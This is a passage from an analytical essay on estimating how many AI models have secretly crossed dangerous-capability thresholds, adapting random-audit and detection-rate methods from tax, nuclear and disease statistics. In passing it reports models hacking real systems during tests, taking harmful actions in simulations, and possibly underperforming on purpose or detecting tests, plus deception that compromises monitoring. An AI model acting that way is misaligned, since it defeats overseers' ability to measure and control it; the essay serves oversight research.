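| AAL-1 | Several versions of a model through an API, for a few weeks or months | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Some model internals, test logs, decision records and staff interviews, for months | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
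| AAL-3 | Full access to all models and relevant staff, for years | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks, including of hardware, with unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

AAL-1 is too weak for finding undeclared crossings, because auditors would rely largely on what the company told them. At AAL-2, they could rerun some of the developer's tests, look for signs that a model was deliberately underperforming, and check that the model they were testing was the one in use. They would have to assume that the areas they sampled were representative unless they chose those areas at random, in which case they could calculate the likely error.

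AAL-3 could also help with the model list. Auditors would track how a company used its computing power, which should reveal any large training run it hadn't disclosed. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 if companies and funders invested soon, and AAL-4 by late 2027.

Auditors may not need the deepest access for every question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied the auditors' size, how much of a model they could see and how many queries they could make. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than a view of the model's internals when measuring whether the model treated two groups differently on average. Access to internals was decisive, however, for detecting whether a developer had swapped in the model's response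 to a different input.

The second task is closer to a compliance audit, where the developer may have something to hide. But the audited models in both tasks were small classifiers the researchers had trained themselves, so the results are only suggestive for large models. The experiments still support giving auditors more queries and computing power when a developer won't share a model's internals, at least for questions about average behaviour.

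Outside investigators can get much less access than these proposals call for, even after a serious incident. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could address only seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

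### Who could require random audits

Illinois has the most useful law so far, because its yearly audits will cover every large developer. Levi and colleagues note that auditors must have technical expertise in AI safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards. Illinois would only need to add random selection within each company. The state could supply the random numbers and require auditors to examine the models or decisions selected.

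The published results would also need more detail. Developers have to post only a "high-level summary" of the audit report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. To estimate a breach rate, an outsider would need to know how many models were on the list, how the auditors selected their sample and how many breaches they found in each stratum.

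Because developers choose and pay these auditors, someone should also check the auditors' work. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) propose that regulators pick a small percentage of audited systems at random and evaluate them fully, running each system together with its developer and auditor. Both work for Eticas.ai, a company that audits software under New York City's hiring law, and they point out that auditors rely on data from the companies they audit. In Illinois, such checks could catch an auditor who had accepted a scope decision that suited the developer, but they would miss companies that never had an audit, which was the main problem in New York.

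California is still deciding how its auditors will work. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, which could include rules for random selection. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that a newer bill, the Assure Act, would place outside auditors in those companies and extend the state's rules to model development. The extension would matter for internal models, which existing rules on public reports don't cover. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for auditors.

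The commitments are voluntary at the US federal level. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They have set no date for the auditors to finish their work. The European Commission's powers apply case by case, so it might need a separate legal reason to examine each model that a lottery picked.

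The 2026 proposals cover auditors' access in much more detail than how to select what to audit. Brundage and colleagues mention random sampling mainly as a way to check logs and records for omissions. Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to choose some pieces of research at random to track trends. Neither paper proposes drawing models at random from an industry-wide list to estimate how many have crossed a threshold.

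### Cost, secrecy and security

The 30 audits in the invented example would cost between $9 million and $18 million at AAL-1, and at least $30 million at AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain, and auditing one company several times should cost less per audit because some expenses are shared. Thirty million dollars is a lot for a state agency but under 1% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI alone spent on computing for research and development in 2024. A levy on large developers could pay for the audits without letting any company choose its own auditor.

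Skilled auditors may be harder to find than money. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Estimates also need to be timely. The IRS published its tax gap estimate for 2014 to 2016 in October 2022, and an AI estimate with a six-year delay would describe models that hardly anyone still used. A regulator could audit a few randomly chosen models each month and update its estimate as results came in, although the early estimates would be very imprecise.

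Companies also worry about trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that even ordinary API access can help someone work out how a model is built or train a copy. But companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers. In a merger, for example, a separate team may study confidential files in an isolated "clean room" and take no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, with auditors working on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and legal penalties for leaks.

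Security is the more serious objection, because a thief who obtained a model's weights could run it without safeguards, and every additional person with access adds some risk. Auditors could reduce that risk by testing models on the developer's own machines without holding a copy of the weights. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer chip, might eventually let auditors run tests without seeing the model or showing the developer their questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

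Publishing the overall estimate reveals much less than publishing an ordinary audit report, because the regulator has to release only the number of models in each stratum, the number audited and the number of breaches. If a stratum is so small that these figures would identify a particular model, the regulator can combine it with another in the published version and keep the separate weights for its own calculations.

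## Correcting for breaches that auditors miss

In the invented example, auditors examined 20 of the 62 known undeclared models and concluded that 3 of them (15%) had crossed a threshold. The 15% estimates the share that these auditors would flag if they examined all 62 models. The true share could be higher if their tests were too weak to detect crossings among the 17 models that passed, or lower if they wrongly flagged a model that hadn't crossed.

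### A correction for misses and false alarms

Medical researchers have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. They correct the result with a formula that also works for audits:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (detection rate + specificity − 1)

The observed rate is the share of audited models in which auditors report a breach. The detection rate is the share of true breaches that auditors find among those they examine. Specificity is the share of compliant models that auditors pass, so the false alarm rate is 1 − specificity.

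To see where the formula comes from, consider how a model ends up with a finding against it. Either there is a breach and the auditors catch it, or there is no breach and they make a mistake, so

observed rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction.

If the auditors catch 60% of crossings and never raise a false alarm, the corrected rate is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%, which is about 16 of the 62 models. If they also wrongly flag 5% of the models that haven't crossed, the corrected rate is 0.10 / 0.55, or about 18%, which is 11 models. On average, nearly one of the three findings would then be false.

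The auditors also examined 10 declared models and found unmet duties for 2. If they catch 80% of unmet duties and raise no false alarms, the estimated share of declared models with unmet duties rises from 20% to 25%, or 7 to 8 of the 30. The detection rate is higher here because a missing safeguard usually leaves a gap in the company's records, while drawing out a dangerous capability takes skill.

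The corrected rate of crossings depends heavily on what the outsider assumes about the auditors:

| Detection rate (invented example) | No false alarms | 5% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38% | 29% | 17% |
| 60% | 25% | 18% | 10% |
| 80% | 19% | 13% | 7% |

All nine figures come from the same audit result. False alarms affect the estimate so much because most of the models haven't crossed a threshold, so even a small error rate produces several false findings. With a false alarm rate of 15%, false alarms alone would account for all three crossings, and the estimate would fall to zero.

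In AI audits, missed breaches are probably a bigger problem than false accusations, because a wrongly accused developer has a strong reason to contest the finding and show its evidence, while nobody appeals a mistaken pass. Appeals can also overturn correct findings, especially when the developer knows more about the model than the auditors do, so auditors should record their conclusions both before and after any appeal.

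The correction also widens the margin of error. With perfect detection, the audit result was consistent with 3 to 21 crossings among the 62 models. If auditors catch exactly 60% of crossings and raise no false alarms, the 95% range is 5 to 37. If they had found no crossings at that detection rate, up to 13 models could still have crossed, compared with 7 if detection were perfect.

These calculations take the 60% as given. In a real audit, somebody would have to estimate it, and tax authorities have spent decades trying to estimate the equivalent figure for their own audits.

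### Comparing one auditor with another

The IRS once measured how much evasion its auditors missed by checking their work. In a 1976 study, examiners audited tax returns without seeing the reports that employers and banks file about people's income. Other examiners then rechecked some of the returns using those reports, and found a lot of evasion that the first audit missed. From this and some smaller studies, the IRS calculated multipliers to scale up what auditors found, ranging from 1.0 to 3.28 depending on the type of income or deduction. A multiplier of 3.28 means that for every dollar auditors found, they missed another $2.28.

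According to the IRS, the 1976 study was its last of this kind in which auditors worked without the reports. Giving auditors better evidence improves their work, but the agency then can't use that evidence to check the audits.

Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, took a different approach, called detection-controlled estimation, which uses differences between examiners to estimate what they missed. It has one equation for the breach and another for its detection:

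propensity to evade = *β*₁*X*₁ + *ε*₁

share detected = *β*₂*X*₂ + *ε*₂

*X*₁ stands for what the IRS knows about the taxpayer, such as income, marital status and whether they run a business or a farm. *X*₂ stands for the examiner's identity and seniority and the complexity of the return. The *β*s are weights that the method estimates, and the *ε*s are random variation. If the propensity to evade is zero or less, the taxpayer is honest. If it is positive, it equals the income the taxpayer hid. The second equation gives the fraction of hidden income that the examiner finds, with values below zero treated as zero and values above one treated as one.

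Feinstein estimated both equations together by looking for the weights that made the actual audit results most likely. An audit can come up clean because there was nothing to find or because the examiner missed it, so

P(clean audit) = P(no breach) + P(breach) × P(missed)

In the invented example, 17 of 20 models passed, a pass rate of 0.85. A breach rate of 25% and a detection rate of 60% would give that pass rate (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.85), but so would a breach rate of 50% and a detection rate of 30% (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.85). A single pass rate is enough to calculate only the product of the breach and detection rates, here 0.15, and many pairs of rates have that product.

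Comparing audit teams helps narrow down how many crossings they miss. Suppose three teams each examine a large random selection of similar models and report crossings in 24%, 15% and 6% of them. The models are alike on average, so the differences must come from the teams. If there are no false alarms, the first team catches four times as large a share of the crossings as the third.

That still doesn't show how much the first team catches. If it catches everything, 24% of the models have crossed and the three teams' average detection rate is about 63%. If it catches 80%, 30% of the models have crossed and the average is 50%. Feinstein's method in effect picks out the best examiners in the data and gives them the highest detection rates, from about 75% to over 90% depending on the version of the statistical model. Those rates depend partly on the assumed mathematical form of the equations.

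Feinstein applied the method to 2,267 random audits for 1982 and 3,050 for 1985. In each year, 43 examiners had handled at least 15 of the cases, enough to estimate each examiner's detection rate. The average examiner found about 50% of the evasion. The multipliers were 1.94 for 1982 and 1.96 for 1985, with 90% ranges of roughly 1.6 to 2.4, so auditors had missed nearly a dollar for every dollar they found.

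By this method, people who filed returns in 1982 underreported their tax by $47 billion, close to the $46.2 billion that the IRS had estimated with its own multipliers. That agreement is encouraging because the IRS had checked some returns a second time, while Feinstein compared examiners who had each seen different returns. But both estimates scale up results from the same audit programme, so they would both omit any evasion that neither method could detect.

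Some of the detailed results are harder to believe. Senior examiners appeared to find less than junior examiners in 1982 (37% against 50%) but more in 1985 (52% against 34%). The 1982 estimates also implied that exaggerated deductions were slightly harder to detect than hidden income, although deductions leave a paper trail. When Feinstein instead assumed that examiners had found every exaggerated deduction, the overall multiplier for 1985 rose from 1.96 to 2.77. Feinstein warned that the method is better at comparing examiners than at measuring how much each one finds.

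Another version of the model showed that examiners found a larger share of evasion when there was more of it, perhaps because they tried harder when something looked wrong. Auditors may similarly catch an AI model far above a threshold more easily than one just over it. If so, no single detection rate would suit every breach.

### Nuclear plants and air pollution

Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, had earlier applied the same idea to an industry more like AI, analysing more than 1,000 Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspections of commercial reactors. As in AI, a few companies ran complicated systems, and a missed violation could contribute to an accident. The statistical model allowed for violations that inspectors didn't detect and ones that lasted from one inspection to the next. Feinstein used it to rank plants by their tendency to break the rules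 and to study how detection varied among inspectors.

Feinstein also examined the relationship between undetected violations and "abnormal occurrences" at the plants. An AI regulator could do the same as a rough check on its estimates. If the estimates are sound, developers estimated to have the most missed breaches should tend to have more safety incidents later. The regulator would have less data, though, because inspectors can return to the same reactor for decades, while developers replace their models every few months.

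Inspectors may also fail to report violations they have seen. Konisky and Reenock used detection-controlled estimation to study enforcement of the US Clean Air Act. They treat a firm's compliance record as the result of both the firm's behavior and the inspector's reporting, because community pressure and an agency's structure affect officials' incentives to report violations. AI auditors may similarly have an incentive not to report violations where developers choose and pay them, as in Illinois, and better tests won't help if auditors don't report what they find.

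### Objections to the tax method

The IRS still uses detection-controlled estimation. For 2014 to 2016, the method raised the estimate of tax that individuals failed to report from $145 billion a year to $278 billion, according to GAO. Nearly half of the official figure is therefore evasion that no auditor found. For people who run their own businesses, the method raised the estimate from $34 billion to $80 billion.

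The main criticism is that the IRS scales up its results only to what a hypothetical best examiner would have detected. Comparing examiners can't uncover a kind of evasion that they all miss, so the estimate leaves it out.

The method can also overestimate noncompliance. Feinstein assumed that examiners never report evasion that didn't happen, which matched IRS "folklore". But if the examiner who reports the most evasion is just the most suspicious, the method counts that examiner's false findings as real evasion and scales up everyone else's results to match. This could easily happen in AI, where it is often debatable whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a team that needs unusually little evidence to report a breach would appear to be the best at detecting them. IRS officials told GAO that it is unclear whether the method overestimates or underestimates noncompliance.

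The method also needs a lot of audits. To estimate an examiner's detection rate for one type of income, the IRS generally needs that examiner to have audited at least 15 returns that include it. Officials said their smaller random samples may make this difficult. In the invented example, the 20 audits of undeclared models would be enough to estimate the rate for only one team, leaving no other team for comparison. An AI regulator would need several years of audits before it could use the method, and by then both the models and the auditors' tests would have changed.

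Validation is also difficult, because the IRS says it can't audit the same taxpayer twice. It came close in a pilot where two groups of examiners independently reviewed the same returns, all from people with more than $30 million of income. One group normally conducts the random audits, and the other specializes in very wealthy taxpayers. According to GAO, early results showed that the two groups generally identified different potential problems. If the regular examiners usually overlook what the specialists look for, the IRS estimate doesn't include it.

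GAO recommended that the IRS investigate why its auditors miss so much. According to a GAO update, the IRS replied in July 2025 that it was working with an outside group on a new method and planned to use it in a report due in summer 2026. The programme of the Tax Policy Center's *16th Annual IRS/TPC Joint Research Conference on Tax Administration*, held in June 2026, listed a talk by the IRS economist Alex Turk on a "Leave One Out Estimator" for audits with imperfect detection. The agency's regular update of its tax gap estimates, due in autumn 2025, was late. Johnson writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the head of the IRS has questioned how useful the estimates are and is reviewing the data and methods behind them.

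### What random audits missed among the rich

The best evidence that the auditors in a programme can all miss the same thing comes from *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025). In 105,167 random audits for 2006 to 2013, auditors found that people across most of the population had failed to report 4% to 5% of their income, compared with only 0.6% among the richest 0.01%. Either the very rich were unusually honest, or they were hiding income in ways that the auditors didn't find.

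Other IRS audits pointed to hidden income. Apart from its random audits, the agency audited about 17% of the top 0.01% each year, mostly people it had reason to suspect. The auditors recommended an extra $967 million a year in tax. Even if everyone else in the group had paid in full, the group would have evaded at least 1.2% of what it owed, compared with the less than 0.05% implied by the random audits.

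Guyton and colleagues then used later disclosures to check the earlier audits. From 2008 the US government cracked down on hidden offshore accounts, and tens of thousands of people came forward. A few of them had already been through a random audit. After auditors began checking whether people had declared their foreign accounts, they examined 41 taxpayers who later disclosed a tax-haven account for the first time. They flagged fewer than 5, a detection rate below 10%. They also checked 98 people who later joined a disclosure programme for offshore evaders and again flagged fewer than 5, a rate of about 4% at most.

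These figures may be too low. The groups are small, and some people may have had legitimate accounts and not known about the reporting rule. Anyone whose account was uncovered in an audit would probably have declared it then, so they would not appear among the people who came forward later. To get around this, Guyton and colleagues looked at everyone in the random audits. People came forward with undeclared foreign accounts far more often than auditors found them. Nearly 7% of the top 0.01% eventually appeared on the lists of likely offshore evaders, which certainly didn't include every evader.

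Auditors also missed evasion inside private businesses whose profits are taxed on the owners' personal returns. When they audited owners, they rarely examined the business's books, and they found that owners had not reported about 5% of their income from these businesses. In separate random audits, they examined the books of 4,515 S corporations, which are one type of such business, and found that the companies had left out about 20% of their net income. AI auditors could make a similar mistake by testing a model on its own when the company's staff use it with tools and other software that make it more capable.

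Correcting for offshore accounts and private businesses raised the estimate of total unreported income by only 11% to 29%, but it raised the top 1% of earners' share of that income by 9 to 33 percentage points. A single multiplier for the whole population would have hidden this, because scaling up a figure close to zero leaves it close to zero. An AI regulator should therefore correct each group of models separately, particularly if it suspects that breaches are harder for auditors to detect in internal models than in released ones.

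Those ranges are wide because the estimates depend heavily on assumptions. The economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter argued that an earlier version of the paper overstated evasion at the top. Reck, Risch and Zucman (2021), who co-wrote the paper, replied that the amount was uncertain but that the critics had not disputed the basic problem with random audits. The evidence that auditors missed offshore accounts is much stronger than any estimate of how much money was in them.

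Guyton and colleagues think random audits missed this kind of evasion because of the procedures of the time, under which general-purpose examiners lacked the specialist staff and information to uncover complicated schemes. They don't think random audits have to miss it. Random selection makes the sample representative, but the result can't include breaches that auditors can't detect.

### Capability tests that understate a model

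AI auditors face a difficulty that tax examiners don't. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task has the ability, but a failure may only mean that auditors used poor prompts, gave the model too little time or didn't connect it to the right tools. Test results therefore tend to put a lower limit on what a model can do. Some models may also do worse on tests than they could, because of how developers trained them or because they detect that they are being tested.

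The simplest approach is to treat an understated capability as an audit error and include it in the detection rate. To detect a crossing, auditors have to draw out the capability and then correctly judge that it exceeds the threshold. If they draw it out 75% of the time and judge it correctly in 80% of those cases, their detection rate is 0.75 × 0.80, or 60%. Better judgement alone could not raise the rate above 75%. An outsider whose detection rate already accounts for weak testing would count the same misses twice by adding a separate allowance for it.

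Tests can also cause false alarms, because they only stand in for the real task. An auditor who relied only on OpenAI's three hacking tests, for example, could flag a model that hadn't reached the company's High threshold.

### Auditing the same model twice

An AI regulator could have two teams test the same model separately, without knowing each other's results, whereas the IRS can't audit a taxpayer twice. If the developer preserves the model's weights, both teams can examine exactly the same system.

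The overlap between their findings gives an estimate of the detection rate, by the same logic as marking fish in a lake. Write *b* for the number of breaches the second team finds, and *m* for the number of those that the first team found too. Then

first team's detection rate = *m* / *b*

Suppose both teams examine the same 20 undeclared models in the invented example. Each finds 3 crossings, and 2 of them are the same. The first team caught 2 of the second team's 3 crossings, so its estimated detection rate is 67%, and the estimated number of crossings among the 20 models is 3 / 0.67, or 4.5. But with so few findings, the 95% range for the detection rate is 9% to 99%. If the second team had found 30 crossings and the first team had caught 18 of them, the range would be 41% to 77%. At the rate in the example, the teams would have to examine about 200 models to find that many.

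A bigger sample doesn't help if both teams miss the same crossings. Suppose 5 of the 20 models have crossed, 3 obviously and 2 in ways that only a specialist would notice. If both teams find only the 3 obvious ones, their findings overlap completely, so their detection rate appears to be 100% when it is really 60%.

The second team should therefore work differently from the first. It could have more time, specialists in the dangerous field, or access to the model's internals, much as the second examiners in the 1976 tax study had records that the first lacked. This would cost more per model, but the regulator would need the second team for only a random part of the sample.

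*Statistical Analysis of Compliance Using the NRP Data* (Feinstein, 2004) describes how the IRS planned to check its own screening in its random audits of 2001 returns. To save effort, the agency accepted some of the sampled returns without contacting the taxpayer, handled others by letter and fully audited the rest. It also set aside about 1,100 returns to audit regardless of the screening result, so that it could see what the screening missed. An AI regulator that checks most models on paper could do the same by fully testing a few randomly chosen models that passed the paper check.

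### Planting cases with known answers

A cheaper way to measure auditors' detection rate is to give them models whose status the regulator already knows. The regulator could take declared models with strong evidence of having crossed the threshold, mix them with old models that are certainly too weak to have crossed it, and add them all to the audit queue without their names. The detection rate is the share of the strong models that auditors flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of the weak models they flag.

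The regulator can plant as many cases as it can afford instead of waiting for auditors to find real breaches. If auditors flagged 12 of 20 strong models, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, with a 95% range of 36% to 81%. Even if auditors raised no false alarms, the corrected share of crossings in the invented example could range from 19% to 42%. That range does not include the uncertainty from which 20 models the auditors happened to draw.

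Twenty weak models would be too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely. If auditors wrongly flagged one of them, the estimate would be 5%, but the 95% range would reach 25%. Any rate above 15% would be enough to explain all three crossings the auditors found.

Planted cases also have to resemble real ones. Developers may have declared their strongest models because the evidence was impossible to ignore, so auditors would catch those models more easily than undeclared ones. The estimated detection rate would then be too high, which would make the corrected breach rate too low. Auditors might also recognize a well-known model by its writing style. To make harder cases, a developer could train a copy of a model to have an unusual but harmless skill that appears only with certain prompts, and the regulator could count how many audit teams find it.

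Planting a test breach is easier when the breach is an unmet duty. With the regulator's agreement, a developer could switch off a safeguard on a test copy of its system, or remove some entries from a copy of its logs, and see whether the auditors notice.

### Scoring old audits by later discoveries

Breaches discovered after an audit show what the auditors missed. For example, if an auditor had passed Anthropic's safeguards during the months when its biological weapons filters were not running for contractors, the regulator could record a miss, but only if Anthropic's commitments covered contractors.

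Counting only the breaches discovered after an audit would make auditors look worse than they are. Suppose 10 audited models had crossed a threshold and the auditors caught 6. The developers would declare those 6, leaving 4 for others to discover later. A count based on those 4 would put the auditors' detection rate at 0%, when it was 60%.

The regulator can avoid this by retesting a random sample of the models it has audited, whether they passed or failed, with the better methods available a year or two later. This requires developers to keep the weights of old models. Retesting would also catch some crossings that two teams working at the same time would both miss, because the later testers would know techniques that neither team had.

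Some of the threshold crossings found by retesting an old model will not be the auditors' fault, because tools released since the audit can make the model more capable. The retest should therefore include a run with only the tools that existed at the time of the audit. If the model crosses the threshold in that run, the auditors missed the crossing. If it crosses only with the newer tools, the original pass may have been correct, but the model now needs a new scope decision.

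## Using evidence from models that were not chosen at random

No regulator yet requires random audits of AI models, so most of the evidence available to outsiders comes from tests that developers agree to, complaints by watchdogs, leaks by staff, and incidents. Whether these sources cover a model is often related to how dangerous it is. This causes selection bias, because the models that outsiders have evidence about differ systematically from the rest.

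### Who picks the cases

With voluntary tests, developers decide which models to submit and evaluators decide which to accept. A developer that fears the result may hold a model back, which makes the crossing rate among tested models too low. Evaluators with few staff prefer to spend their time on the most capable models, which makes the rate too high. The test results alone don't show which effect is larger.

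Tests also produce many of the incidents on record. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models, reported 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 cyber test runs, 17 of them involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the developers' cyber safeguards. That month OpenAI also disclosed a break-in at a real website, described in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The site shared its name with a fictional company in a test run by Irregular, OpenAI's testing partner. A developer that refuses outside testers will have no incidents of this kind, so ranking companies by incidents would penalize those that allow the most testing.

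Watchdogs choose their targets using public documents. The 2026 complaints against OpenAI, for instance, relied on frameworks and system cards that OpenAI had published. If a company publishes little, watchdogs have few documents to compare, so a count of complaints misses many breaches at secretive companies. Watchdogs also pursue the most suspicious cases, so the share of their complaints that prove correct would overstate the breach rate among all models.

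Leaks depend on who is unhappy enough to talk. Staff rarely risk their jobs to reveal that a scope decision was sound, so leaks are almost all bad news. They also come only from companies where the person has worked. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, said neither company was "acting with responsibility". An outsider can't record such a general accusation as a breach for any particular model.

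Incidents become known when a model causes harm and somebody notices, and widely used models have more opportunities to cause harm. A model that could help make a biological weapon may never have a user who wants one, so a lack of known incidents is weak evidence that the model is below the threshold. The share of models above the threshold is probably higher among those that cause serious incidents than among models overall.

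Confirmed cases from any of these sources still set a minimum for the number of undeclared crossings. If outsiders have confirmed two, there are at least two, however they found them.

### The model that UK testers didn't get

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, without first giving it to AISI, which had tested earlier Anthropic models. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

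Anthropic responded publicly only in its launch announcement, which Jones quotes. The company described the model as "only available to a set of US organisations" and said it was working with the US government to expand access "as quickly as possible". It gave no specific reason for leaving out the British testers and later declined to comment to Politico.

The US government may have been the reason. Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that an official called this the policy for "every new frontier model". According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the request also applied to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which launched on September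 22. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the same week as Mythos 5.1, and AISI had tested Astra before its release. Unless American officials had tested Astra first, they weren't applying the policy to every model.

Restricted access doesn't fully explain the decision either. Ticong points out that Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected American organizations, yet let AISI test it. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid another critical report, since AISI had described Mythos 5's misbehaviour only weeks earlier. The timing is the only evidence for that motive, and Anthropic itself published the unflattering finding that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

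How an outsider would interpret the missing test depends on the reason for it. If Anthropic feared the result, the refusal is evidence that the model was dangerous. If the White House was holding back every new model, the refusal is not specific evidence about Mythos 5.1, although new models as a group are more likely than older ones to have crossed a threshold. American organizations also had access to the model, so outside groups may have tested it without publishing the results.

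The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said on October 12 that AISI would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Narayan was "very confident" about testing the latest models but would not promise that the arrangement was permanent. Testing remains voluntary in the US too. A June 2026 executive order asks companies to submit models for 30 days of testing before general release (Chatham House, 2026, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*).

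### Worst-case bounds

The safest way to use voluntary tests is to work out what the crossing rate could be if nothing is known about the untested models. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach in the late 1980s. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) uses it to estimate how many people had caught the virus when hardly anyone had been tested.

Take a separate scenario in the invented example, with no random audit. Developers submit 25 of the 62 known undeclared models to outside tests, and 2 prove to have crossed a threshold. The overall rate combines the tested and untested models:

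crossing rate = (25/62 × rate among tested models) + (37/62 × rate among untested models)

Two of the 25 tested models (8%) have crossed. The other 37 are untested, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 2 in 62 (3%), if none of them has crossed, to 39 in 62 (63%), if all of them have. The gap between these bounds always equals the untested share, here 60 percentage points, so narrowing it without further assumptions requires testing more models.

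The range was even wider for COVID-19. By April 6, 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population, so the results alone left a range of possible infection rates more than 99 percentage points wide. Manski and Molinari narrowed it by assuming that tested people were at least as likely to be infected as untested people, which was reasonable because people usually needed symptoms or close contact with a case to get a test. With a further assumption about test accuracy, the range became 0.1% to 51.7%.

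Imperfect tests widen the AI range only slightly, far less than the 37 missing tests do. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) adds the detection rate to the calculation. If outside testers catch at least 60% of crossings and raise no false alarms, there could be about 3.3 crossings among the 25 tested models instead of 2, and the upper limit rises from 63% to 65%.

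Stoye also shows that a seemingly harmless assumption can partly determine an estimate before any data are seen. Manski and Molinari assumed that between 10% and 40% of negative test results were wrong, so at least 10% of tested people would count as infected even if every test came back negative. An outsider estimating AI crossings should therefore put limits on the share of crossings that testers catch, not on the share of passed models that have crossed undetected.

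### Are untested models more dangerous?

For AI, the natural assumption is that untested models are at least as likely to have crossed as tested ones, which is the reverse of the COVID-19 assumption. If so, the rate among untested models is at least 8%. The overall rate is then also at least 8%, or about 5 of the 62 models, and the upper limit stays at 63%. Under the COVID-19 assumption, the overall rate would instead be between 3% and 8%.

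HIV surveys offer some support for the idea that developers who expect bad results are more likely to refuse outside testing. *Adjusting HIV prevalence estimates for non-participation*, which studies surveys where people can decline a test, cites evidence that people who know or suspect they are HIV positive decline more often. According to *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates*, some fear that others will find out, and some see no need to repeat a test. Developers are in a similar position when they have run their own tests before deciding whether to allow outside testing, especially if a bad result would force them to add expensive safeguards and they can refuse without giving a reason.

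The assumption that untested models are at least as dangerous as tested ones is less plausible when the untested models are mostly small ones that no evaluator wanted to test. Suppose the 62 undeclared models consist of 22 large and 40 smaller ones. Developers submit 20 of the large models and 5 of the smaller ones, and both crossings are among the large ones. The rate among tested models is then 10% for large models and zero for smaller ones. Applying the assumption separately to each group gives at least 2.2 crossings, or about 3.5% of the 62. The 8% floor was higher because it treated untested small models as at least as dangerous as a tested group made up mostly of large ones. An outsider should apply the assumption only between models of similar capability.

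An outsider can also assume a limit on how much the untested models differ from the tested ones. Stoye expresses this limit in odds. Among the tested models, the odds of having crossed are 2 to 23. If the odds are twice as high for untested models, they are 4 to 23, which is a chance of about 15%. About 5.5 of the 37 untested models would then have crossed, for a total of about 7.5 including the 2 tested models.

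| Odds of crossing for untested models, relative to tested ones (invented example) | Estimated crossings | Share of 62 models |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 3.5 | 6% |
| The same | 5 | 8% |
| Twice | 7.5 | 12% |
| Five times | 13 | 21% |
| Ten times | 19 | 31% |

Someone who believes the odds are between one and five times as high would report 8% to 21%, which is far more useful than 8% to 63%. But no test result supports the limit of five. Publishing the whole table lets readers who disagree about developers' motives choose their own row.

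### Weighting by the chance of a test

An outsider who wants a single estimate can weight voluntary tests like random audits, giving more weight to results from the kinds of models that are rarely tested. But nobody has set each model's chance of being tested, so the outsider has to estimate it.

Chen, Li and Wu (2018), in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*, give a formula for doing this with opinion polls of volunteers, which for AI models becomes

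estimated crossing rate = (1/*N*) × the sum of *y*/*p* over the tested models

Here *N* is the number of models on the list, which is 62. For each tested model, *y* is 1 if it has crossed and 0 if it hasn't, and *p* is its estimated chance of being tested. Researchers usually estimate *p* with a logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from known characteristics. For AI models, these could include training compute, release date and whether the public can use the model. The outsider needs the same information about the untested models, which is another reason to keep a good model list.

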